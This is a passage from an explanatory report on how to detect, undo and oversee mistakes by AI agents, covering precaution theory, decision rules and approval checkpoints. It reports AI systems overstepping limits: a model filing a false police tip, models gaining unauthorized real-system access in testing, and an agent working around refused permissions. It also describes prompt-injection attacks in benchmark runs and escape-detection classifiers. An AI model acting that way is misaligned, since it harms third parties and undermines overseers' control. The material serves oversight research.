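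### How long mistakes go unnoticed

All these models include a date by which the information arrives, but in practice somebody has to notice the mistake. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

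The 81 days include both the time to discover the tip and the time to report it, and better monitoring shortens only the first. The length of the delay is also a poor measure of the harm. The police had marked the tip as spam, so its influence set probably stayed small. If a detective had followed it up, most of the damage might have happened in the first week. In the earlier example with a daily cost, a four-day delay was enough to make an action not worth taking.

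Some mistakes are found only when someone reviews old records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cases from cybersecurity testing and found that several models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. When detection depends on such reviews, the delay depends mainly on their schedule. If an operator reviews its records every 90 days and mistakes occur evenly over time, an average of 45 days passes between a mistake and the start of the next review.

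Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check, a classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For behavior the classifier recognizes, the delay is nearly zero. It might not have stopped the false tip, since the model was supposed to be using webpages. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports a similar case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In both cases the access was part of the task, and the model erred in how it used that access.

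One incident can't establish how long detection usually takes, and a list of discovered incidents can make detection look faster than it is. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes surface after 10 days and the other half after 200. Sixty days after the agent starts work, every mistake on the list will have taken 10 days to find, while the true average is 105. The mistakes that take longest to find are missing from the record at first, and they do the most damage when their influence keeps growing.

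An operator could measure the delay more directly by planting harmless errors, such as a wrong extension number in a supplier note, and timing how long people and monitors take to find them. If they find 30 of 50 within a month, 40 percent of such errors last longer than a month. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and someone has to keep a list of them so that any left can be removed when the test ends.

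### Outputs that spoil their own evidence

A mistake can also become harder to recognize over time. Suppose an employee checks the purchasing note against last month's invoices. The supplier has become used to advance payment and now bills for it, so the invoices agree with the note. Invoices from before the agent sent its orders would have been good evidence, but last month's are partly a result of the note.

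In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a formal model under the name performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In their model, the data depend on the prediction rule that people are using. If θ is the rule, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from its use. A rule θ* is "performatively stable" if it fits the data it produces better than any other rule would:

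θ* = the θ that minimizes the average error on data from D(θ*)

Retraining on fresh data leads to a stable rule if the world reacts weakly enough to the rule's predictions, but those predictions may be far from what would have been true without the rule.

Suppose 10 percent of suppliers would insist on advance payment if the agent had no influence on them. The agent offers advance payment more often when it estimates that this share is higher, and suppliers come to expect what they are offered. If the agent's estimate is θ, the actual share becomes 0.1 + 0.8θ. Starting from an estimate of 10 percent, the agent observes 18 percent, then about 24 percent, and eventually settles at 50 percent, where 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. An auditor who compared the estimate with the suppliers' behavior would then find no error, although the agent's offers have made suppliers five times as likely to insist on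 advance payment.

The manufacturer could discover this by randomly choosing a group of suppliers to whom the agent never offers advance payment. About 10 percent of them would ask for it, as long as they don't hear what the others receive. The precision of this comparison is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of suppliers affected by the agent's estimate. It is highest when half the suppliers are affected, and falls to zero as the unaffected group shrinks to nothing.

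Gans's result is also limited by his assumption that more adoption always makes harm easier to find. That is reasonable for harms that are obvious when they occur, such as a crashed system. But some harms can be found only by comparing work the agent affected with work it didn't, and full adoption leaves no unaffected work to compare. An operator who wants to learn from real use should therefore keep some work unaffected by the agent, even if the operator is confident that everything could be reversed.

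When no comparison group exists, the operator can still choose which evidence to rely on. Anything in an output's influence set is poor evidence for that output. The operator can use a provenance graph to exclude the agent's own summaries, but the graph won't show that a supplier changed its billing, and memory laundering can hide an influence even from someone who reads the text. It is simpler to prefer evidence older than the output. The supplier's contract, for example, predates the note, so the note can't have affected it.

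### Undoing the effect and keeping the lesson

Once someone has found the mistake, counterfactual equivalence has a disadvantage. It also removes anything the agent could have learned from the error, so the agent may misread the same email again.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that restores the agent's surroundings and context but keeps a separate memory of what went wrong. The system saves a checkpoint before each action. A reviewing model examines the agent's progress from time to time, or when the agent reports being stuck. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system picks the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. Before restoring it, the system extracts lessons from the steps it will discard.

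The memory holds the task's goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current state, because a statement such as "the door is open" may be false after the rollback. The agent should treat any observation that depended on an undone action as history and check it again.

On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, an agent running the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.75 percent of tasks with the full system, which restores earlier states and keeps lessons. The rate was 70.48 percent with lessons alone, 69.37 percent with rollback alone, and 67.89 percent for a standard agent with neither, so rollback alone helped very little. Across three benchmarks and three models, the full system had the best success rate in eight of nine combinations. The tests used simulations and tasks with files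 that the software could restore, and they measured whether the agent finished its task, not whether the mistake still influenced it.

A lesson kept from a mistake is also a stored output derived from that mistake. Like the rejected cheats in Vaid's experiments, a note reading "we wrongly recorded that this supplier wants advance payment" might still lead an agent to copy the error. A note reading "compare payment terms with the contract before storing them" keeps the useful part without repeating the error. A lesson can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent that generalizes too far from one failure may rule out options that would have worked. If the agent concluded that supplier emails are never reliable, it would ignore the next real change in terms.

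Repair software has to allow for this exception. MemoRepair, for example, would withdraw any lesson drawn from a bad item, along with the rest of that item's influence set. To keep the lesson, the operator could have a person approve it and store it as a new item, with its origin on record. If the mistake was storing someone's private information, the lesson must not contain any of that information.

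The operator should also keep a record of the mistake outside the agent's memory, where the agent can't read it. The record should include the dates when the agent wrote the output, when something first used it, and when someone discovered the mistake. If a rollback erases those dates, the manufacturer will have repaired the note but won't know how long the mistake took to find, which it needs to know to decide what the agent may do next time.

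## Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

A record of past mistakes lets an operator estimate how often an agent is wrong, which was taken as given in the calculations of quasi-option value. An operator who installed the agent last week has no such record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes "risk", where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from "uncertainty", where they know only the outcomes, and "ignorance", where they can't even list all the outcomes. An operator who knows that a stored payment term may be wrong, but not how often such terms are wrong, faces uncertainty. An operator who can't say what other agents might eventually build on that term faces ignorance.

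### What the Rio Declaration requires

The best-known advice for such cases is the precautionary principle, often summarized as "better safe than sorry". Its most quoted official version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to put off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

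The phrase "serious or irreversible damage" determines when the principle applies. Because of the "or", serious damage is enough even if someone could repair it, and, read literally, so is permanent damage that hardly matters. When the principle applies, governments lose only one excuse for waiting, and they can still reject a measure that costs too much for what it achieves.

Other versions have different triggers. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity* notes that the convention's preamble refers to a threat of "significant reduction or loss" of biological diversity, without mentioning irreversibility. At the Wingspread conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

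In the purchasing agent's case, the Rio wording would stop the manufacturer from refusing a cheap check just because nobody had proved that wrong notes lead to losses. The Wingspread wording would require someone to show that a note was safe before the agent could use it.

### The charge that everything is irreversible

Some of Fisher's critics said in the 1970s that every event is irreversible because time doesn't run backward. If so, the Rio trigger excludes nothing. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts the premise. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Postponing an oil project in Alaska for five years also causes a permanent loss, because nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Sunstein adds that whether an act is reversible depends on how one describes it. A government can remove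 a highway it built in May, but it can't go back and use the land for something else that May.

Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, agrees that nobody can reverse time but, like Abel and colleagues, treats irreversibility in practice as a matter of degree. Ruhl also objects to using "irreversible" as a synonym for "bad", since an irreversible change can have good effects, bad effects or both.

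In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each sense, he identifies what kind of thing the word applies to and whether it only describes that thing or partly evaluates it. This weakens the charge considerably, because the claim that everything is irreversible seems true only in the thermodynamic sense, and thermodynamic irreversibility is no reason to avoid anything. When a doctor calls nerve damage irreversible, it means a function won't come back, which is bad for the patient. When an economist calls a cost irreversible, it means somebody can't get their money back. Deleting the purchasing note is always thermodynamically irreversible, but if a backup exists, the manufacturer loses no function and almost no money.

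The charge fits a lot of careless usage. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles in which one of these concepts played a substantial part, and found that 74.7 percent never defined it. They also found two uses that are easy to confuse. A change can be irreversible relative to a timescale, like the melting of a glacier that might re-form over many thousands of years, or terminal, like an extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines the relative kind, calling a disturbed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer.

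Some changes meet that definition and others don't, but anyone who uses it has to name a timescale. Suppose the manufacturer's software deletes unconfirmed notes at the end of each month. A wrong note is then reversible over a year, provided nothing has copied it, but irreversible over the afternoon in which the agent sends an order.

The speaker should also say for whom the change is irreversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, call a change irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions:

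- The party can expect the effects to last for its lifetime or longer.
- The party can't undo the effects and can't acquire the means to do so.
- The effects destroy something that the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or create something that it has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

Their main case is land in Tanzania, where the government gave foreign investors 99-year leases. The country may get the land back, but for the farmers who used it the change is permanent. An agent's stored outputs can also have effects that are reversible for one party and permanent for another. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly records that a small supplier delivers late. The manufacturer could correct the record in a minute, so it would call the error reversible. The supplier cannot see or change the record, and it might go out of business before anyone corrects it.

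### Lost options and losses without a substitute

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two ideas in mind, the first of which is option value. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. His argument extends the reasoning behind a hold to cases where the odds are unknown.

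The other is the loss of something with no real substitute, such as a species. Sunstein argues that money doesn't replace such things, even if someone accepts it. He doesn't mean that they are infinitely valuable, since people give up only so much to protect a beach or keep up a friendship. Pols and Romijn similarly separate substitutes from compensation. In an example they take from another author, a loaf of bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water, but it isn't a substitute for the water.

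Most derived artifacts are useful only as means to an end, so losing one is trivial if the agent can produce an equivalent. The manufacturer can safely delete a cached price comparison, a weekly summary or an order template as long as the sources still exist. Some of these losses are permanent, because the agent may never write exactly the same sentences again, but permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions. Sunstein makes the same point about losing a wisdom tooth, which never grows back.

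A file made from other records can become irreplaceable when those records disappear. Suppose the agent summarizes a phone call with a supplier, and a cleanup program deletes the recording a week later. During that week, anyone can recreate the summary from the recording. Afterwards, the summary is the only account of what the supplier promised. An operator who sorts files by type will miss this change because the summary itself is the same as before.

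Other losses have no substitute from the start, such as provenance that nobody recorded at the time or invoices from before the agent's first order. The same is also true if the agent sends a customer's medical details to the wrong company. This destroys no file, but no later action can make that company unaware of the details. Pols and Romijn give nuclear waste as an example of irreversible harm done by creating something, and a leaked document seems to belong in the same category.

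An action can raise one of these concerns without the other. A payment is the clearest case for option value, but money is easy to replace. Old recordings may have almost no option value, because nobody expects to need them, yet deleting them may destroy something irreplaceable. Sunstein admits that the second concern, irreplaceability, is hard to turn into a rule. An operator can use it to decide what to look for before deleting something, but not how much to spend on keeping it.

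### Whether precaution condemns every course

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that its strong versions are incoherent (*Precautions & nature*). A regulation against one risk always creates others, so a principle that forbids creating risks also forbids the regulation it requires. He does not object to weak versions, and cites the Rio Declaration as an example.

Either choice in a decision can also cause irreversible losses, as in Pindyck's model of pollution control. Sunstein points out that cutting fossil fuel use may lead countries to build more nuclear plants, which could also cause irreversible harm. American courts that generally favored injunctions (orders to stop a project) in environmental cases made an exception when the injunction itself would cause irreparable environmental harm. For example, blocking a logging road could prevent crews from removing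 diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

The manufacturer has the same difficulty. It may lose a customer for good if it puts an order for an urgently needed part on hold, and it may destroy the only account of a phone call if it deletes a suspect summary. A rule against all irreversible losses would forbid releasing the output, holding it or deleting it.

One reply is that precautions should be proportionate. In David Resnik's version, as described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A reasonable measure is effective, proportionate to the threat and worth its cost, among other things. An overnight hold on payment terms would probably qualify, but a ban on storing any notes would not. Resnik distinguishes plausible from probable. A threat is plausible if there are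 good arguments for it, for instance because something similar has happened before. A misread email is therefore a plausible threat even if nobody knows how often agents misread emails.

Another reply is to set a threshold of severity. Sunstein argues that an irreversible change justifies special precautions only if it is for the worse and reaches a certain size. This removes most conflicts, because few agent outputs and few delays could do that much harm. It doesn't help when both acting and delaying could.

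In those cases, the operator has to compare which later options each course rules out. The operator can often do this without knowing the likelihood of each loss, which Sunstein's approach of weighing the likelihood and size of losses on all sides requires. If the manufacturer holds the order tonight, it can still send it tomorrow, but if it sends the order now, it may be unable to stop it later. This is a reason to hold, as long as the supplier's quote stays open. Pols and Romijn describe an extreme case in which the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and only killing the tigers would save the antelopes. A species will die out either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to choose one course over the other.

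These replies seem to answer the charge of incoherence, though each makes the principle weaker and more dependent on judgment. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, an article in *Risk Analysis*, also conjectures that the principle can be a coherent decision rule.

In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected the presumption that environmental harm is irreparable and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. It added that environmental injury is often permanent, so the balance will usually favor an injunction if such injury is likely. Two years later Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that a harm arises before any damage to the environment, because officials who start a project without studying its effects are less likely to stop it once it is nearly finished, whatever they learn later. His argument is about the psychology of decision-makers, so it doesn't require knowing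 the probability of environmental damage. Similarly, an employee who has planned a month of production around the agent's summary may be reluctant to hear that the summary is wrong.

Precaution also imposes burdens, and Sunstein warns that they may fall on the people least able to bear them. If the manufacturer holds every payment for a week, the delay will hurt its smallest suppliers most.

### When better science justifies more prevention now

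People often use the prospect of better knowledge as an argument for waiting. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when it is an argument for acting sooner. In their model, society consumes a product that may turn out to be toxic. It consumes c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the damage in the second period is

x(δc₁ + c₂)

where δ is the share of the first period's consumption that is still toxic, and x is the unknown harm per unit. Between the periods, researchers report new evidence about x. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that have the same beliefs today, one of which expects more informative research. The precautionary principle has support in this model if that society should consume less now.

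Better research has two opposing effects on how much society consumes today. Society can adjust its later consumption to the evidence, so it can expect to be better off, which is a reason to consume more now. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will react strongly to good or bad news, and people who want a reserve against that variation will consume less now.

The outcome depends on two properties of society's preferences. Let v be the value it places on consumption in the second period. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much it dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly it responds to a riskier future by setting more aside. Better research justifies more prevention now only if

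P ≥ 2A

The urge to build up a reserve has to be at least twice as strong as the dislike of risk. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. For risks in general, it is sufficient only within one family of preferences. Gollier and colleagues prove that outside that family, there are always some cases in which better research justifies less consumption now and others in which it justifies more.

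Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. At a consumption level w, A is then γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. Epstein's savings example has the same threshold. The estimates that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can say with confidence whether γ is above or below 1 for real people.

They then added irreversibility by not allowing c₂ to be negative, so that society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. If P ≥ 2A, this constraint strengthens the case for prevention, under the same restrictions on risks and preferences. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, a large improvement in research cut optimal first-period consumption from 10 to less than 2. The cut was smaller when society could remove the stock. With γ at 1, better research made no difference until it was good enough for the limit on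 removal to matter, and then it favored prevention. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and better research sometimes raised consumption and sometimes lowered it.

In the model, society starts with a probability for each possible value of x, and scientific uncertainty means that later evidence may change those probabilities. The model therefore doesn't describe complete uncertainty. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the manufacturer should use fewer of the agent's notes today just because it will know more after next month's audit.

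If the manufacturer can easily absorb the possible losses, its attitude to risk should matter little, and the case for caution rests mostly on irreversibility, as in Arrow and Fisher's original argument. The manufacturer should then ask whether it could withdraw the notes, and whatever the agent had built on them, after a bad audit. That ability corresponds to a negative c₂.

### Keeping options for unknown wants

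An operator may also not know what it will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. He assumed that adding items to a menu never makes it worse. He also allowed someone to prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which would make no sense if they already knew what they would pick.

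Suppose the manufacturer has a year of supplier emails and will hire a new purchasing manager next spring, who may care most about either prices or delivery times. A summary organized around what the manager cares about most is worth 6, and one organized around the other topic is worth 0. If the manufacturer knew which type of manager it would get, having both summaries would be worth 6, the same as having only the right one. If it doesn't know, it may reasonably want both.

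Kreps proved that choices of this kind, given some conditions on their consistency, look like those of someone who is uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M can be written as

V(M) = Σ max U_s(x)

where the sum covers every possible future taste s, and the maximum is the value of the best item x in the menu for someone with that taste. In the example, each summary alone has a value of 6 and both together have a value of 12. The formula has the same structure as the value of waiting with learning, because the choice comes after the uncertainty ends. But it doesn't require odds. U_s combines how likely a taste is with how much it would matter, and choices between menus don't reveal the two separately.

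Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that anyone who never prefers a smaller menu can also be described as an extreme pessimist, who judges each menu by the future taste it would serve worst. This pessimist would value either summary alone at 0 and both together at 6. So an optimist and a pessimist can disagree completely about the unknown odds and still agree to keep both summaries.

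Keeping the original emails is usually better still, because the agent can use them to write either summary, or others that nobody has thought of yet. If the agent writes the price summary and then deletes the emails, only that summary is left. This is probably the strongest argument for reversibility that doesn't require knowing the probabilities, and storing the emails costs very little.

The manufacturer can't use the argument to work out how much to pay for more options, and the argument's starting assumption can be false. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would choose badly if free. A company may similarly prefer not to have certain options. If the emails contain customers' private data, keeping them readable for five years also means that someone could misuse them.

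### Three ways to choose without known odds

The following payoffs, in euros, are invented. The manufacturer doesn't know whether a stored note is right. Releasing it gains 100 if it is right and loses 400 if it is wrong. Holding it for a check costs 40 in lost time and wages, and the check finds every error. Discarding it gains and loses nothing.

| | Note is right | Note is wrong | Average if 5% are wrong | Average if 20% are wrong |
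|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −400 | 75 | 0 |
| Hold and check | 60 | −40 | 55 | 40 |
| Discard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who maximizes expected value needs a single probability. If the manufacturer's best guess is that 5 percent of such notes are wrong, it should release the note. If the guess is between 10 and 60 percent, it should hold the note, and if the guess is above 60 percent, it should discard it.

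Under a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, someone who is averse to ambiguity calculates each option's average payoff under every probability they find credible, then chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. If the manufacturer thinks the error rate could be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the lowest averages are 0 for release, 40 for a hold and 0 for discarding, so it should hold the note.

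Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. The worst results are −400, −40 and 0, so under this rule the manufacturer should discard the note. It would also have to discard every other note with these payoffs, and there is no point in having an agent write notes that nobody may use.

Maximin is the extreme case of the ambiguity-averse rule, in which every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is credible. The two rules can differ once evidence narrows that range. If the manufacturer checks a sample of notes and narrows the range to between 2 and 8 percent, the lowest average becomes 60 for release and 52 for a hold. The ambiguity-averse rule then favors release, as expected value does, while maximin still favors discarding.

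The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under four conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the other options could have unacceptable results, and those results are realistic. The purchasing note meets the last condition and perhaps the first. But the manufacturer cares a lot about the gains, which are the reason it has an agent, and it could survive losing €400. Gardiner's conditions fit the customer's medical details much better, since sending them out gains little and a leak could be unacceptable.

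Some writers on precaution prefer a fourth rule, minimax regret, which compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. Holding the note falls 40 short of releasing it if the note is right, and 40 short of discarding it if the note is wrong. The largest regret is 400 for releasing it and 100 for discarding it, so this rule also favors holding it.

Scholars disagree about which decision rule counts as precautionary. Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, fail or prove unnecessary, but it would do some harm to land animals regardless. With the values he assigns to the outcomes, minimax regret favors adding the chemical. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals, can happen only if the chemical is added. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone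 the precautionary choice, while Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

The loss of 400 assumes that nobody can take the note back. If a reliable undo limits the loss from a wrong note to 60, releasing the note now has the highest expected value for any error rate up to 62.5 percent, up from 10 percent. The ambiguity-averse choice also changes from hold to release, since releasing averages 68 even at an error rate of 20 percent. A manufacturer with such an undo hardly needs to know how often its agent is wrong. But until it has tested the undo, it should assume a possible loss of 400 and hold the note.

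## Where oversight can place its checks

A hold before release is one of several checks an operator can use. Partnership on AI recommends layering them, because no single check catches every failure. A person or a program can step in at six points.

| Point | What goes in | What someone checks | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The agent's next tool call | Whether this type of action needs permission | Whatever that one call affects | A harmless call can store an output that does harm later |
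| Before storage | A draft note and its sources | Whether the sources support the note | Everything that might read the note | There are too many notes, and most never matter |
| Before first reuse | A stored note and the task that needs it | Whether the note is right for that task | Everything the agent would make from the note | Some readers get around the check |
| Before summarizing | The notes to be merged | Whether each note is confirmed and traceable | Provenance, and the correct notes in the same summary | The summary can add an error of its own |
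| Before an outside commitment | An order, message or payment, with its history | Whether it does what the company wants | Outsiders and money | The faulty note and template stay in use |
| After discovery | The mistake and its known dependents | What to withdraw and rebuild | Later work | Provenance is missing, or the orders have already gone out |

### Approval by type of action

Most guidance on agents puts the check before the action and decides by type. Waghmare and Sufi give the most detailed version, with five classes:

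- **R0, no effect.** The call changes nothing, and the agent may act freely.
- **R1, restorable.** Someone can restore the earlier state exactly, so the agent acts and then reports.
- **R2, compensable.** A known further action leads to a state the user accepts, at a limited cost. The agent asks first or spends from an approved budget.
- **R3, hard to recover.** Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The agent asks every time.
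- **R4, irreversible.** The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for. The agent never does this on its own authority.

The class depends on both the tool and the details of the call. A call that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. They put 62 percent in R0, but of the 203 tools that can change something, they put 115 in R4.

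Tool makers' labels often differ from Waghmare and Sufi's. Tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their draft labels for 118. The hints were stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. For 20 tools, an operator who trusted the hints would have let the agent act alone where the draft labels required approval.

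The draft labels are not a firm standard either. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Both depend on the company's circumstances, which can't be inferred from a tool's name.

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents on two benchmarks to see where different rules would have stopped the agent for approval. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read, and in 29 runs the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action.

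| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Five classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read data in a session, the session guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page can send data out, because the address can carry data to the site's owner. All 11 extra attack actions depended on this treatment of web reading. The replay is therefore stronger evidence for this precaution about web requests than for using five classes instead of two. The five classes also did not reduce the number of approvals, which stayed at about 1.6 per harmless run.

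A restorable action isn't necessarily safe, as another result shows. Saving a copy of a file before the agent added text to it made 15 such additions restorable, which removed the need to ask about them. Fourteen of the 15 came from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions.

*POLAR* replaces the classes with a score from 0 to 1 for the best available way to undo a call. In tests, it refused any call that scored below 0.80. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, the average task score improved in 8 of 18 combinations. The gains were largest for weaker models handling airline bookings. Scores often fell in retail, where the software blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. In a separate test on airline bookings, a version that refused almost every change did about as well as the full one (gains of 0.087 and 0.080), so the benefit may have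 come from refusing more often rather than from the finer scale.

Few tool calls appear to be irreversible. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by the company's customers and judged 0.8 percent irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 125 calls a day would take one irreversible action a day on average. Claude also found some safeguard for 80 percent of the calls and some human involvement for 73 percent, though the latter figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

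The researchers couldn't link separate calls into sessions, so Claude judged each call on its own. Storing the purchasing note would almost certainly have counted among the other 99.2 percent. The figure helps estimate how many outside commitments agents make, but not how many of their outputs are easy to undo a month later.

### How people answer approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, since most requests may deserve approval. Testing for carelessness requires including requests that users should reject.

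In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40 percent of the actions that overreached, and 12 of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

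Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. When asked, they approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably shorten the total time, including setup (129 seconds versus 142). The groups may have differed in other ways, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules.

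People may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 28 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42 percent in the last, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit better than earned trust. However, the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents' code may have improved.

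Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

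Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so they may have moved from approving each step to watching the work. Watching can catch mistakes that are visible while the agent is working, but an observer would have had no reason to interrupt over the purchasing note, because it read like any other note.

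A model can take over some of the approvals. In tests, Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar feature, reports that about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption. Such a reviewer saves users' attention, but it can check only the actions sent to it. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project folder without this review, because users can inspect the edits through version control. An agent that kept its notes in that folder could save an incorrect note without any check.

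### What Article 14 lets an overseer reverse

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. These duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

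A purchasing agent for machine parts would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would. Suppose the screening agent rejects an applicant with a career gap and stores a note that career gaps predict early resignation. It then uses the note to rank the next 50 applicants. A recruiter notices the rejection and reverses it.

On a literal reading, the recruiter has reversed the output, but this is restoration of a single decision. Counterfactual equivalence would require the company to find the note and rank the 50 applicants again without it. Article 14 doesn't mention outputs that depend on other outputs, or compensation such as an interview for someone who missed one. A provider could apparently comply with this clause by adding a button that changes one decision back.

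The word "reverse" could be read more broadly. The article states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a reversal that leaves the same error harming 50 other people serves that aim poorly. A lawyer could also argue that a system with known false information in its memory has not halted in a safe state. These seem like good arguments, but until a court or regulator accepts them, an operator should assume that "reverse" covers restoration at most.

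Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the user of the system acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement if they judge it disproportionate. Lawmakers placed this check before first reuse rather than relying on anyone's ability to reverse the result later.

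### Before storage

A check before storage would have caught the purchasing note before anything depended on it. Few systems have such a check. Ding and colleagues found that only 68 of the 435 works they examined addressed how to decide what an agent should keep, and that most memory software extracts facts by a fixed rule.

*When Not to Write Memory* (2026) proposes a separate program that examines each candidate memory and its sources, then accepts it, rejects it or sends it to a person. The program tests whether repeated observations are independent. In the purchasing agent's case, six orders and a later invoice might look like seven confirmations of advance payment when all of them come from one misread email. The program has to inspect the original events to detect this, because a summary would hide their common origin.

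People can't do this for every note. In the long-conversation run described earlier, a model produced 967 memories. Checking each for 30 seconds would take about eight hours, and the agent might never use most of them.

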